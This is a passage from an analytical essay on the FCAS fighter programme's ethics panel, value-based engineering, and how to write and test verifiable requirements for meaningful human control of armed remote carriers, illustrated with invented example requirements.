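When the panel discussed the white paper on 30 April 2021, one objection was that the checklist was too generic. According to the FCAS Forum minutes, it would suit Facebook or a self-driving car just as well, so nobody could derive "ethics by design" from it. The proposed alternative was to work closely with pilots and other operators to study particular uses, define the ethical design requirements clearly, and give them to the engineers as standards in an "ethics roadmap". Grohs had asked for more or less the same thing a year earlier.

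### Value-based engineering, step by step

The panel also looked for a method for producing such requirements. In February 2021 it held a workshop on value-based engineering with Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body, published a standard on this method, IEEE 7000, in September 2021. Two other standards organisations, ISO and IEC, adopted it in 2022.

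The clearest military illustration does not concern FCAS. Hofstetter and Verbovszky (2023), in *How AI learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"*, imagine the Gepard, a retired anti-aircraft tank with a crew of three, as an uncrewed robot called the Smart Gepard. *Innere Führung* is the leadership philosophy of the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, which expects soldiers to follow their conscience as well as orders. Their study for the Defense AI Observatory, a research centre at the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg, goes through the method roughly as follows:

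1. **Describe the system and its context.** The team decides whether it is examining only the software or also the sensors and the network that feed it. The context determines who the stakeholders are. A demonstration model mainly concerns auditors, procurement agencies and researchers, whereas a robot in combat also affects soldiers, civilians and enemy governments.
2. **Collect values.** A "value lead", a specialist trained in ethics who has to keep their own opinions out of it, asks the stakeholders about the system from three angles. Utilitarianism asks about its benefits, duty ethics about principles that everyone should follow, and virtue ethics about what using it would do to people's character, for instance whether soldiers would become careless.
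3. **Group and rank the values.** The value lead sorts the answers under core values, and the stakeholders approve the result before anyone ranks it. The ranking takes account of the law and also of the manufacturer's mission and commercial interests.
4. **Write ethical value requirements.** These can be technical, organisational or social, and someone must be able to test whether the finished system meets them.
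5. **Assess the risks.** For each requirement, the team asks what could prevent the system from meeting it, and chooses controls against that.
6. **Design the system.** The controls become system requirements for the developers. A greater risk gives a requirement more weight.

The table follows one value through the later steps. The middle column comes from the study, and the right-hand column applies the same steps to the radar example.

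| | Smart Gepard | Armed carrier (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Core value | Human dignity | Human dignity |
| What it means for this system | A person authorises fire | People who arrive after the pilot's consent remain protected |
| Ethical requirement | The display shows the probability that the target is a legitimate enemy and a countdown of how long firing would be useful; a person presses a button to hand over the engagement | The carrier blocks the launch if it detects a bus within 420 metres of the truck |
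| Risk | The countdown is correct only for data that the developers have already used | The software fails to recognise the bus |
| Control | Test the countdown on new data and publish the test data with the system | Test with many kinds of bus, in poor light and bad weather |

The method's main advantage is that an auditor can follow the chain in both directions. An auditor who wonders why the carrier checks a radius of 420 metres can trace the number back to a concern about people on the road. An engineer who later wants to shorten the radius to save computing time can see what they would be giving up.

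Testers can measure whether the countdown is accurate, but an accurate countdown does not show that the person who presses the button has made a real decision. Hofstetter and Verbovszky therefore go too far when they conclude that this method makes the ethics of an AI system measurable. The countdown might even make the decision worse, because an operator watching a display count down from five feels pressure to act before it reaches zero. The operator also gets a probability but no reasons. A better set of requirements would include the evidence behind the label and a minimum decision time, below which the system may not ask for consent. The method allows such requirements, but only if a participant thinks of them.

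If the software is right 98.9 per cent of the time when it gives that figure, about one target in every hundred will be the wrong one on average. The Defense AI Observatory study calls for an assessment of the technology and precautions at the earliest possible stage when a core value is threatened in this way, rather than letting a team rank the threat by its likelihood like an ordinary risk. It does not establish how many errors would be too many.

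### Ten officers and a standard that may not fit

The study also shows how hard it is to collect values. *Wie KI Innere Führung lernt* (Hofstetter, 2022), an earlier German version, draws on interviews with ten Bundeswehr officers. Hofstetter does not claim that the group is representative. Such interviews often begin to produce the same terms after ten or twelve people, but these did not. The officers associated Innere Führung with dozens of things, from adventurousness to restraint.

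The officers agreed more about responsibility. All of them supported the use of AI and thought that only the military leader who uses it can be responsible for it. One doubted that anybody could hold the developer responsible for something programmed five years earlier. In return, they wanted realistic training, standards for how often the software may be wrong, and the freedom to decide for themselves whether to use it.

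The last condition would be hard to meet with a remote carrier. A pilot who distrusts the target recognition software can hardly search 400 square kilometres without it, and switching it off might mean giving up the mission. A requirement based on the officers' answers would therefore have to give the pilot another way to work, such as using the carriers only as remote cameras.

Hofstetter has a professional interest in the method's success. She is the value lead of GhostPlay, a Bundeswehr-funded project on military decision-making software to which the Defense AI Observatory belongs, and she jointly runs the company 21strategies. Her interest is a reason to look for a second opinion on the claim that IEEE 7000 is fully applicable to defence, though the claim may still be right. Hofstetter and Verbovszky themselves report that a vote in the standards body on whether the standard should cover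 defence systems was very close.

The panel was less certain. FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) says that the standard may not fully apply to FCAS, and the Forum's minutes of March 2023 repeat the doubt. The minutes say that speakers gave reasons but do not record them.

One possible reason is that the software is difficult to specify. Koch, in *Value-Based Engineering und Standardisierung von KI im Bereich Verteidigung*, considers it very difficult to describe the behaviour of AI in detail, and says that certification can mainly cover how developers built it. An engineer who requires a neural network to recognise buses cannot write down in advance what it should do with every image it might receive. The standard helps people decide what they want from such software, but does not make its behaviour easier to describe.

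### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

In April 2021 the panel decided to build the Ethical AI Demonstrator, a simulator that would let officers, engineers and politicians try making a decision with AI support. Its organisers hoped users' reactions would help them find ethical requirements that engineers could use alongside the military and technical ones.

In a scenario much like the radar example, a drone searches for the SA-22, a Russian air-defence system usually mounted on a heavy four-axle truck. Its crew can have it ready to fire in about five minutes, and it can launch a missile four to six seconds after detecting a target. The truck is easy to mistake for a construction vehicle, and the crew can hide the weapons under a tarpaulin. Koch and Grohs note in their slides that some customers mount the system on German trucks, so the software cannot simply classify German-looking trucks as friendly.

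Koch (2022), in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, explains what the user does. The user plays the operator of the sensors on a remote carrier that flies ahead of the fighter, and has to find and identify enemy vehicles, sometimes with AI support and sometimes without it. With support, the software highlights possible targets on the screen and adds the type of vehicle and a level of certainty. The user can then open a dialogue for each object and ask for three kinds of help:

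- an enlarged image that marks the features the software recognised;
- a breakdown of which sensor tipped the scales, and how confident the system is in each one;
- a check against those rules of engagement that a simple program can evaluate.

In the version the panel saw in October 2021, the user could confirm the target, reject it or ask for more information. The third choice is valuable because it means a user who is unsure doesn't have to guess.

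But asking takes time. At the April meeting someone objected that 30 seconds for a decision was very unrealistic in an aircraft and that 3 to 5 seconds was more usual. In the French experiment even trained aircrew took longer than 5 seconds on average over a single question, so a pilot might not finish using even one kind of help in time. The sensible reply in the FCAS Forum minutes was that the system should provide information early enough to give the operator more time. For remote carriers, that makes sensor range and the timing of the first alert part of human control.

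The panel also argued about the percentages on the screen, and the FCAS Forum minutes record no agreement. Some members pointed out that 80 per cent seems high to one person and low to another. On the legal side, someone said that rules of engagement would never set a clear percentage at which an operator may confirm a target, and that the person who acts remains responsible. Another comment, from an operator's point of view, was that decisions without AI also rest on probability, since nobody can be certain in fog or under stress.

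Koch thinks engineers can translate part of the rules into software. In German military reporting, "possibly" already means less than 30 per cent, "likely" 30 to 90 per cent, and "probable" more than 90 per cent. Engineers could program a system not to attack automatically below a set probability. But he warns that a threshold may imply that it is acceptable to attack two civilians in every hundred attacks. He also thinks such rules cannot capture proportionality at all.

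He proposes starting with software that checks only the simple rules and leaves the complex ones to a person. The software could take over more as the operators' trust in it grows. If first impressions anchor that trust, as Scielzo and Lin concluded, it is a poor basis for expanding the software's role, and measured error rates would be safer.

By March 2023 the organisers had shown the panel two versions of the simulator. Neither Koch's paper nor the minutes report any trial results, such as how often users chose the right vehicle, how long they took, or whether they rejected more mistakes after seeing the highlighted features. The German air force told the developers that recognising the target in this scenario without AI would be hopeless. If so, the comparison with and without AI could show that the software finds more trucks, but not whether users notice when it finds the wrong one.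 To test that, the developers would have to plant errors.

### What the panel wrote down

The minutes of the panel's fourth to seventh meetings, held from April 2021 to March 2023, contain aims, proposals and many questions, but no list of ethical requirements. Some of the questions recur from one meeting to the next.

| Subject | What the documents record | What an engineer would still lack |
|---|---|---|
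| The human role | A call in April 2021 to define it; in October 2022 and March 2023 the minutes still ask what humans should take over | The decisions that belong to the pilot |
| Confirming a target | The demonstrator's user confirms, rejects or asks for more | The minimum time and information, and what happens if the user does not answer |
| Probability | Disagreement in October 2021 | A threshold, or a decision to do without one |
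| Lost link | An open point in the white paper; in October 2022 the minutes ask what happens if communications fail | A rule for each stage of an attack |
| Limits on the machine | A call for "guard rails" in March 2023 | The limits themselves |

Koch's paper comes closer to a list of requirements, with four major ones for software that supports responsible decisions: awareness of the situation, identification of responsible options, plausible proposals, and resilience against failure or enemy interference. All four are reasonable, but they are headings, and somebody would still have to write the actual requirements under them. For example, "plausible" could mean that a pilot understands the proposal in three seconds or that an engineer can explain it after a week.

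Almost three years passed between Grohs's request and the March 2023 meeting. Part of the delay was justified, because nobody had settled how the air forces would use their remote carriers, and a rule for a truck near a village would be wrong for a missile over the sea. The minutes from October 2022 record questions about how specific a catalogue must be, since more definition also limits flexibility, and whether it should apply generally or to each use.

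The panel could still have written requirements for one case. It had a scenario, a vehicle and a simulator, as well as officers, lawyers and engineers. It could have decided, for that truck and that drone, how long a confirmation remains valid and what the carrier does without a link. Grohs could then have criticised these provisional answers, and people working on other cases could have identified where their requirements needed to differ.

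The panel also lacked authority. One view in the minutes of March 2023 was that politics and ethics should define which decisions an AI may make at all. That is a fair division of labour, but the panel could not make that political decision or oblige a ministry to make it. Some of its members were also unsure what they were looking for, and the points for further work in October 2021 included the question "what is precisely the ethical challenge?"

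### Legitimacy without obligation

The main criticism of the panel is that it gave FCAS legitimacy without binding anyone. Airbus helped to found it, and Florian Keisinger, one of the engineers behind the white paper, opened the October 2021 meeting with Koch. The minutes do not commit Airbus or the defence ministry to adopting the panel's conclusions. Yet Airbus could tell parliament and the public that churches, campaigners and academics had been discussing the ethics of the aircraft from the start.

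Koch unintentionally gives the critics some support. He recommends that defence projects include visible analyses of controllability and accountability from the beginning, because otherwise the large expense of military AI would hardly win political, social or financial backing. He also has ethical reasons for these analyses, and there is nothing wrong with wanting public consent. But if the analyses are also a condition of funding, their organisers have an incentive to avoid a recommendation to stop the project.

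Value-based engineering is supposed to guard against this. One of the ten principles in Koch's slides is that an organisation should actively consider not investing in a system if there are ethical grounds against it. By contrast, a comment in the October 2021 minutes was that the discussion should not turn to whether to have AI, because AI is already everywhere. That was only one comment, but the panel's task was to shape a programme that governments had already begun, and the minutes do not show it considering which parts Europe might do without.

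The organisers' side replies that giving up the technology would mean giving up the means to act responsibly. Koch argues that automation is indispensable for understanding a complex situation, and that harm to civilians cannot be reduced without that understanding. He adds that democracies must be able to defend themselves "at machine speed" if necessary, and warns that exaggerating the risks may itself become a risk by preventing innovation.

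This is a strong argument against keeping all AI out of the aircraft, because a pilot with two sensor carriers and good recognition software may well notice a bus that a pilot without them would miss. But it does not address the charge about obligation. Someone can want the recognition software and also want a rule, binding on the manufacturer, that the carrier never fires on an outdated consent. Specifying the technology properly matters even more if responsible action depends on it.

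The panel deserves credit for publishing minutes in which members call the checklist too generic, the decision times unrealistic and the ethical problem unclear. A body that existed only for publicity would probably have left those criticisms out. The panel also helped the people who would build and use remote carriers understand each other's problems. That may have influenced the design in ways that no document records and an inspector therefore cannot check.

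### After the joint fighter

The timeline by Koch and Grohs ends with a new technology roadmap, due in July 2023. Beside it they wrote "Umsetzung der AG-Einsichten?" ("Implementation of the panel's insights?"). Three years later, France and Germany gave up the joint fighter.

Most of the panel's work does not depend on that aircraft. IEEE 7000 is an international standard that any manufacturer can use. The demonstrator puts its user in charge of a remote carrier's sensors, so it would suit a Eurofighter pilot directing a U740 about as well as the pilot of the fighter that will no longer be built. Grohs's break points apply to chains of functions, which will exist in any combat cloud that the two countries continue to develop. The white paper's open points remain unresolved for whichever carrier Germany buys.

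The programme left no set of ethical requirements that the next customer could copy into a contract. This matters more now than it would have in 2020, because Germany may choose a carrier whose airframe and basic software come from outside FCAS. "Ethics by design" assumed that ethical requirements would be set before the design. For a carrier that already flies, the defence ministry would have to put its demands into the tender, the mission software and the acceptance tests. A company can price or refuse those demands only if they are stated exactly.

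## Writing a requirement that can be checked

Suppose the German defence ministry's tender for its new drone contained a single sentence about ethics: "The pilot shall have meaningful human control." Every bidder could agree to it, and if the ministry later refused an aircraft because its pilots had only three seconds to decide, the manufacturer could reply that three seconds was enough time for meaningful control.

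Engineers have standards to prevent this kind of dispute. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), international standard 29148, defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. A condition is a measurable circumstance or event under which the requirement applies, such as "while the link is down". The sentence in the tender has no condition.

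### What makes a requirement good

The standard lists nine characteristics of a good requirement, according to the software supplier Modern Requirements. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), defines them. Five of them are enough to show what is wrong with the tender.

| Characteristic | Meaning | "The pilot shall have meaningful human control" |
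|---|---|---|
| Necessary | A need or a higher-level requirement calls for it | Passes |
| Unambiguous | All intended readers can interpret it in only one way | Fails: people define both "meaningful" and "control" differently |
| Singular | It states one capability, quality or limit | Fails: it covers information, time, power to intervene and responsibility |
| Feasible | The makers can achieve it within their limits of cost, time, technology and law, at acceptable risk | Unknown: nobody can price it |
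| Verifiable | Someone can show the approving authority that the system meets it | Fails: it gives no measure |

"Meaningful" is the hardest part of the requirement to make checkable. *Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2021) treats the word mainly as a sign that people still have to define the concept together, which a manufacturer can't do alone.

Replacing "meaningful" with another adjective doesn't help much. INCOSE advises against vague words, including "sufficient", "adequate", "appropriate", "effective" and "reasonable". This rules out Article 36's "adequate" information and the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" as contract language, though both may be good policy.

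The sentence also has the wrong subject, the pilot. INCOSE asks writers to choose a subject and verb that suit the thing they are specifying. The manufacturer supplies the aircraft but not the pilot, who isn't a party to the contract. A better requirement would cover something the manufacturer builds, such as "The cockpit system shall display the truck's distance from the nearest house". The pilot's duties belong in orders and training standards.

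### Sentence patterns

Many engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English called the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS). Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce developed it while analysing airworthiness rules for a jet engine's control system, and published it in 2009. Their paper, *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS)*, argues that ordinary language is inherently imprecise, and that problems in the first requirements spread to the more detailed ones below, affecting cost and schedule.

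An EARS requirement states any precondition, any trigger, the name of the system, "shall", and the response, always in that order. EARS18 (2018), a page from a requirements engineering conference, illustrates the EARS patterns with aircraft engines. The examples below apply them to the radar mission.

| Keyword | When the requirement applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always | The armed carrier shall record each weapon release. |
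| While | During a certain state | While the truck is within 1 km of the village, the armed carrier shall block weapon release. |
| When | After a certain event | When the pilot orders an abort, the armed carrier shall cancel the launch. |
| If, then | After something unwanted | If satellite navigation fails, then the armed carrier shall navigate by its inertial sensors. |
| Where | Only in versions with a certain feature | Where the carrier has the German permission set, the cockpit system shall request consent to each target. |

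Writers can combine the keywords. "Where" is convenient for an aircraft with several owners because it lets one document contain both the French and the German rules.

The patterns require the writer to state when a requirement applies and which system must act, but they can't supply the content. "When the pilot consents, the cockpit system shall ensure meaningful human control" follows the pattern but is no easier to check than the sentence in the tender, because "meaningful human control" is still undefined.

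### Published steps from the concept to a design

Several groups have tried to supply that content. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, start from the conditions of tracking and tracing. They work at Delft University of Technology, where Jeroen van den Hoven, who helped to formulate the two conditions, is one of the co-authors. They derive four properties that a system of people and AI should have, and illustrate them with self-driving cars and software that screens job applicants:

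1. **A moral operational design domain.** Car makers use "operational design domain" for the conditions, such as types of road and weather, in which a driving system can work. The moral version adds the situations in which it ought to work. A hammer can injure someone, but that is not an acceptable use of it.
2. **Compatible representations.** People and software need matching pictures of the task, of each other's limits and of who is in charge. A car is dangerous if the driver believes that the software has control while the software treats the driver as having it.
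3. **Ability and authority.** A person's ability to control the system should be at least as great as their authority over it, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility. A manager who signs off the software's choice of applicants without looking at them has authority but little ability.
4. **Links between actions and decisions.** A forward link means that people who make a morally significant decision know at the time that they are responsible for it. A backward link means that investigators can readily find the human decisions behind any effect of the system.

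For the armed carrier, the moral domain would include the distance from the village, and the pilot's and carrier's representations would be compatible if they agreed on whether a consent is still valid. A pilot who may veto an attack but has only three seconds to do so has more authority than ability. The fourth property requires more than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge, because somebody must log the decisions so that others can inspect them.

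They don't provide measures for the four properties. They consider all four necessary, but possibly not sufficient even together. Each property is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the case, so an air force still has to work out whether its pilots need 5 seconds or 20.

*Toward meaningful human control of autonomous weapons systems through function allocation* (Canellas and Haga, 2015) approaches the problem through the division of work between people and machines. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the engineer Mary Cummings goes further and sees the whole debate about meaningful human control as being about who should have which role.

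To allocate functions in the radar example, an engineer would list every job in the attack and assign each one to a person or machine. The software sorts the vehicles, the pilot selects the truck, and the carrier steers. The engineer can then quickly spot unassigned jobs, such as noticing that a bus has arrived. The list can also show that the pilot is overloaded, for example with five jobs that are each reasonable but together require 80 seconds of work every minute. Each job also needs a standard of performance, because a pilot who approves by reflex has still selected the target.

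Lawyers have contributed a list of their own. Boutin and Woodcock (2024), in *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, set out characteristics of a system that people can control, which Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), a group led from the U.S. Army's research laboratory, summarise in six points:

- people understand how the system operates and interacts with its environment;
- they can evaluate and monitor its reliability;
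- they can validate that it is usable and serviceable;
- somebody has defined and validated the rules of use and the rules of engagement;
- somebody has done the same for the mission's objectives, targets and restrictions;
- people can exercise judgment about whether a use of force complies with the law.

This list is stronger than the Delft properties on preparation before a mission. Madison and colleagues match its points to existing army practice. For example, subordinate commanders explain the mission and the commander's intent in their own words before an operation, to reveal misunderstandings early. But they also cite the 2015 American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. American forces had rules of engagement but did not follow them correctly. An auditor therefore learns rather little from finding that rules exist. The list also doesn't specify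 how reliable the system must be or how well people must understand it.

NATO researchers have come closest to writing requirements for human control in contract language. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, describes the work of a NATO group whose members included Kate Devitt, Christopher Miller and Axel Schulte. The group drafted sample requirements with "shall" for each of six dimensions of human control: freedom of choice, the ability to influence the system, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do.

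One of these drafts requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. The brackets mark a value that each project has to work out for itself, together with a test. INCOSE forbids the word "sufficient", but here the brackets show that a number is missing. Another draft, which suits lost links particularly well, requires the information that people need to understand the likely situation in which the system will act without supervision. For the armed carrier, the information the pilot needs before consenting would include any road that could bring traffic to the truck within the next minute.

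Boardman and McNeish leave two problems for later work, both important for a pilot with four carriers. People may control each system well and still lose control of the combination, and someone may have to reassess human control quickly during an operation. Measures of meaningful human control are also missing, and after a symposium on the subject, NATO's research organisation, STO, was still calling for ways to evaluate it.

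### A worked set for the radar example

The eight requirements below are made-up examples, not taken from a real programme. They use the figures from the radar example: a truck that drives at up to 40 km/h, a bus at 50 km/h, and a missile that flies for 30 seconds and can't turn away. "Cockpit system" means the displays and software in the command fighter. A "track" is the system's running record of one object's position and type.

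**Matching consent.** *While the armed carrier holds no consent that matches the planned shot in track, weapon, impact area and impact time, the armed carrier shall block the release.*

The carrier may fire only when all four items match, which is one of 16 possible combinations. The time limit applies to the weapon's impact, not its release. Consent to "any radar in the box" names no track, so it doesn't permit the carrier to fire. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that control doesn't require a person to oversee a weapon at the moment it acts, and that set parameters, limited deployments and links to discrete human decisions can establish control. Matching consent links every shot to such a decision.

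**Lost track.** *When 5 seconds have passed since the last sensor update of the track, the armed carrier shall cancel the consent within 1 second.*

In those six seconds the truck can move about 67 metres, far enough to disappear among other trucks. A longer limit would make the carrier more likely to pick up the wrong vehicle afterwards, while a shorter one would cancel consents because of brief sensor faults.

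**Changed scene.** *When the sensors detect that a person or vehicle has come within 450 metres of the truck since the pilot consented, the armed carrier shall cancel the consent within 1 second.*

A bus covers about 420 metres while the missile is in the air and another 14 during the second that the cancellation may take, so 450 metres leaves a small margin. The requirement has a serious loophole, because a carrier that never detects a bus meets it. A second requirement should therefore cover detection: the armed carrier shall detect at least [X] per cent of the people and vehicles that enter this area, in listed conditions of light and weather. Choosing X means deciding how much risk to impose on the passengers, so a programmer shouldn't do it alone.

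**Lost link.** *While the armed carrier has received no signal from the pilot for 3 seconds, the armed carrier shall block each release.*

This requirement forbids the carrier to fire at any target, including a truck the pilot has already chosen, once an outage has lasted three seconds. The carrier can still fire before then. The American directive of 2012 ruled out only new targets. That wording would be redundant here, because the requirement for matching consent already stops a shot at any truck the pilot hasn't chosen, and duplicate requirements cause trouble when somebody later changes one and forgets the other. The stricter wording suits a target on a public road, but perhaps not a warship on an empty sea.

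**Abort.** *While the link is working, when the pilot orders an abort, the armed carrier shall cancel the launch within 3 seconds in at least 99 per cent of cases.*

The requirement gives the system three seconds to carry out an abort, one for the message and two for the weapon to respond. This excludes the pilot's thinking time, which the manufacturer can't guarantee. The limit applies to 99 per cent of aborts because INCOSE advises against absolutes such as "always", so the air force has to accept that one abort in a hundred may come too late.

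**Evidence.** *When the cockpit system requests consent to an attack, the cockpit system shall display the items in Annex A at least 18 seconds before the last moment for release.*

Annex A would list the truck's position and the age of that position, the distance to the nearest house, the sensor readings behind the label "radar", and the latest camera picture. It would name each item because nobody could test a requirement for "all relevant information". The 18 seconds allow six seconds for each of three questions. If less time remains, the system has to withhold the request.

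**One request at a time.** *While the pilot has an unanswered request for consent to an attack, the cockpit system shall hold back each further request.*

If four requests arrive together and the pilot spends 18 seconds on each, a limit of one request at a time means the fourth appears after 54 seconds. A real radar may escape in that time, but without the limit the pilot would face four countdowns at once.

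**Record.** *When the pilot answers a request, the cockpit system shall record the answer, the evidence on display and the name of the person who approved each setting behind the request.*

The settings include the probability threshold for showing a vehicle on the display, the permitted distance from houses and the rule for what a drone does when it loses its link. A record of only the pilot's answer would make it easy to blame the pilot for everything. Even the full record shows only what was on the display, not what the pilot understood. Those who approve the settings should therefore sign a statement of what they knew, such as how often the software mistakes a lorry for a radar.

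### Checking and tracing the set

Engineers should be able to trace each requirement to a reason. In a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) name three main arguments against letting machines select and attack targets without human intervention: machines would be unable to comply with the law of armed conflict, there might be no one to hold accountable, and human dignity would suffer. They use these arguments to distinguish real human control from a formality. The arguments serve equally well as the top-level reasons from which engineers derive requirements.

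| Requirement | Method of checking | Duty or value behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching consent | Simulate the 15 forbidden combinations and count the releases | Distinction; human control over individual attacks |
| Lost track | Cut the sensor updates and time the cancellation | Precautions: checking the target |
| Changed scene | Drive vehicles into the area during trial flights with a dummy missile | Proportionality; the duty to call off an attack |
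| Lost link | Switch off the link at random moments of an attack run | Precautions: no shot that nobody can correct |
| Abort | Time many orders over the slowest route that messages may take | The duty to call off an attack |
| Evidence | Inspect the display and compare its timing with the last moment for release | Precautions; an informed decision |
| One request at a time | Send several requests at once in a simulator | Dignity: a person considers each attack |
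| Record | Ask an outside investigator to name the person behind each setting | Accountability; the tracing condition |

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 calls this traceability. It works in both directions, as in the chains of IEEE 7000, so an engineer can see what a new missile would change. If the missile flew for only 20 seconds, the area around the truck could shrink to about 300 metres, and the carrier would have 40 seconds of the 60-second consent in which to fire, instead of 30.

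### When good requirements conflict

Each requirement may be sound and the set may still fail. Suppose three cars a minute drive past the truck, and each one cancels the consent when it enters the 450-metre area. If the pilot goes through all three questions each time, renewing the consent takes 54 seconds of every minute and leaves six for flying the fighter. After five harmless cars, the pilot will probably stop reading the evidence and just press the button, even though the carrier has met every requirement.

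Software such as NASA's open-source tool FRET, which translates structured sentences into formal logic, can find some contradictions between requirements. It would find none here, because the requirements are logically compatible and conflict only when a person with limited attention has to work under them all. For this reason, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 separates requirements verification, which confirms that the requirements are well formed, from requirements validation, which confirms that they define the system its stakeholders want. Only validation could reveal the problem with the cars, and it would require pilots to work under the whole set at once in a simulator.

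After a car has cancelled the consent, the cockpit system could show the pilot only what has changed. The pilot would need about six seconds to judge this, which brings the total down to 18 seconds a minute, but might miss a slow change in something else, such as the truck's approach to the village. Another remedy is for the carrier to stop asking after two cancellations within a minute and wait until the pilot reopens the request. The air force would lose some opportunities this way, but traffic on a busy road is itself a good reason not to fire. A third option is to ignore cars driving away from the truck. This would spare the pilot many cancellations, but it depends on software that predicts where a driver will go.

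The detection rate for the changed scene is part of the same problem. Making the software more sensitive usually helps it detect more buses, but it will also mistake more shadows for buses and cancel more consents. The value chosen for X therefore also affects the pilot's workload.

Urgent threats cause a different conflict. If the radar is guiding a missile that will reach the fighter in 12 seconds, the evidence requirement prevents the cockpit system from requesting consent. The pilot can turn away and rely on the jammer, but an air force may still want an exception. INCOSE warns against escape clauses such as "where possible" and "as appropriate". An exception is safer if it names the event that triggers it, such as a missile in flight towards the fighter, and if the record shows how often pilots use it. Otherwise a busy squadron may start to treat it as normal procedure.

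### Proportionality without a number

The most serious objection to writing checkable requirements is that proportionality, the hardest question in the law, has no measure. The presence of a vehicle within 450 metres does not establish that an attack would cause excessive harm. Putting that distance in the contract may even do damage, because crews may come to regard any attack with nobody inside 450 metres as approved.

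Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider moral limits the hardest to enforce, because people disagree about them and the relevant features can't be quantified. These limits therefore stay blurred, and the researchers want people rather than software to decide when the system should go beyond them.

The reply is that a requirement doesn't have to contain the judgment. It can specify the conditions under which somebody makes it. Courts work in a similar way: the law doesn't give "reasonable doubt" a percentage, but it does settle who sits on the jury, what evidence they hear and that they are free to acquit. A person who weighs the attack on the radar needs a recent estimate of who is nearby, the reason for the attack, some time and a real option to refuse. Engineers can write requirements for these:

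- *When the cockpit system requests consent to an attack, the cockpit system shall display the number of people detected within 450 metres of the target, the time of the count and the areas that the sensors could not see.*
- *While the link is working, when the mission commander withdraws the reason for an attack, the armed carrier shall cancel the consent within 5 seconds.*

The first mentions unseen areas because "0 people" may mean that the house is empty or that the camera can't see through the roof. The second would matter if planners rerouted the transport aircraft that the radar threatens, a change that no sensor on the carrier could detect.

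The reply is convincing about the manufacturer's part, since a manufacturer can only provide the conditions for a pilot to make a judgment. But it doesn't show that the resulting attacks will be proportionate. A pilot with all the information and plenty of time may still decide badly, and no trial of the aircraft would reveal that.

Much therefore depends on people the contract doesn't bind. One of the concept's originators, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes the relevant human control as a set of processes and rules, not physical control over the weapon. These processes include legal advice, training and the commander's orders, which the air force has to provide itself. It could write requirements for them in the same form, but it could carry on after failing its own test, whereas a manufacturer that fails one may lose the sale.

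## Testing whether the pilot's control is real

An air force can check every requirement in the contract and still not know whether its pilots control the attacks. Testers verify a system by checking whether it meets its requirements, and validate it by checking whether those were the right requirements. They also have to decide whether "the system" means the machine alone or the pilot and the machine together.

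| | Armed carrier alone | Pilot and carriers together |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the carrier cancel the consent within 6 seconds of the last sensor update? | Do trained pilots refuse the required share of wrong targets? |
| Validation | Is 450 metres far enough on the roads where the carrier will operate? | Do busy pilots make decisions that they would defend afterwards? |

Testing the carrier alone cannot show whether the pilot's control is real, because the pilot may approve whatever appears on the display even if the carrier cancels every outdated consent on time. Manufacturers prefer this test because they supply the carrier and can repeat the test cheaply.

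### What each stage can show

Engineers first add up message delays, read the code, and may prove mathematically that a small program never allows a release without a matching consent. But in this analysis, they have to assume how long pilots take to decide, and they cannot tell whether pilots read the evidence.

Simulations without a pilot can test the software in thousands of attacks, with the link failing at a different moment in each. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, accepts in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live tests of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible". It wants testers to keep comparing simulation predictions with physical test results. These comparisons matter because simulated buses vary only as much as the programmers made them vary, and simulated pilots don't get bored as real pilots can.

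Simulator trials with pilots are the first stage that tests the pair. Testers can add radio calls or an incoming missile and give every pilot the same scene, although the pilots know that nobody will die. DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. But surveys are a poor way to evaluate approvals, as the French experiment showed, so testers have to count the mistakes.

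Flights with stand-in aircraft add real delays, noise and physical strain. The MQ-20 that Air & Space Forces Magazine describes working with an F-35 can show whether a pilot's orders reach the software and whether it can interpret them. The MQ-20 has different sensors from the production aircraft, so it cannot show how that aircraft would react to a bus. Prototypes are closer to the production aircraft. In November 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Shield AI's Hivemind software had flown several remote carriers in formation for the first time and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. This is evidence that the machines can coordinate. To learn about control, testers would also need to record what the person supervising the aircraft noticed and decided.

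In operational trials, the people who will use the aircraft operate it themselves. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* describes a trial at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where an experimental unit flew remote carriers with crewed aircraft for several days, outside the usual test environment. The Air Force's operational test centre observed under a new rapid process meant to provide data for fielding decisions much earlier than usual. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Emerald Flag, planned for December, will be the first large exercise for these aircraft. Exercises can show how an arrangement copes with late aircraft, confused radio calls and tired people. They reveal much less about rare mistakes, because if the software never proposes a wrong target during an exercise, the exercise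 cannot show whether pilots would refuse one.

Once the carriers are in service, flight records show how long pilots take to make real decisions and how often they refuse. If the average time to approve falls from 15 seconds to 4 over six months, a squadron has reason to worry even if nothing has gone wrong yet. But the records often don't show whether a decision was right, because nobody may ever find out whether the truck that a pilot refused to attack was a radar.

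### A trial with planted errors

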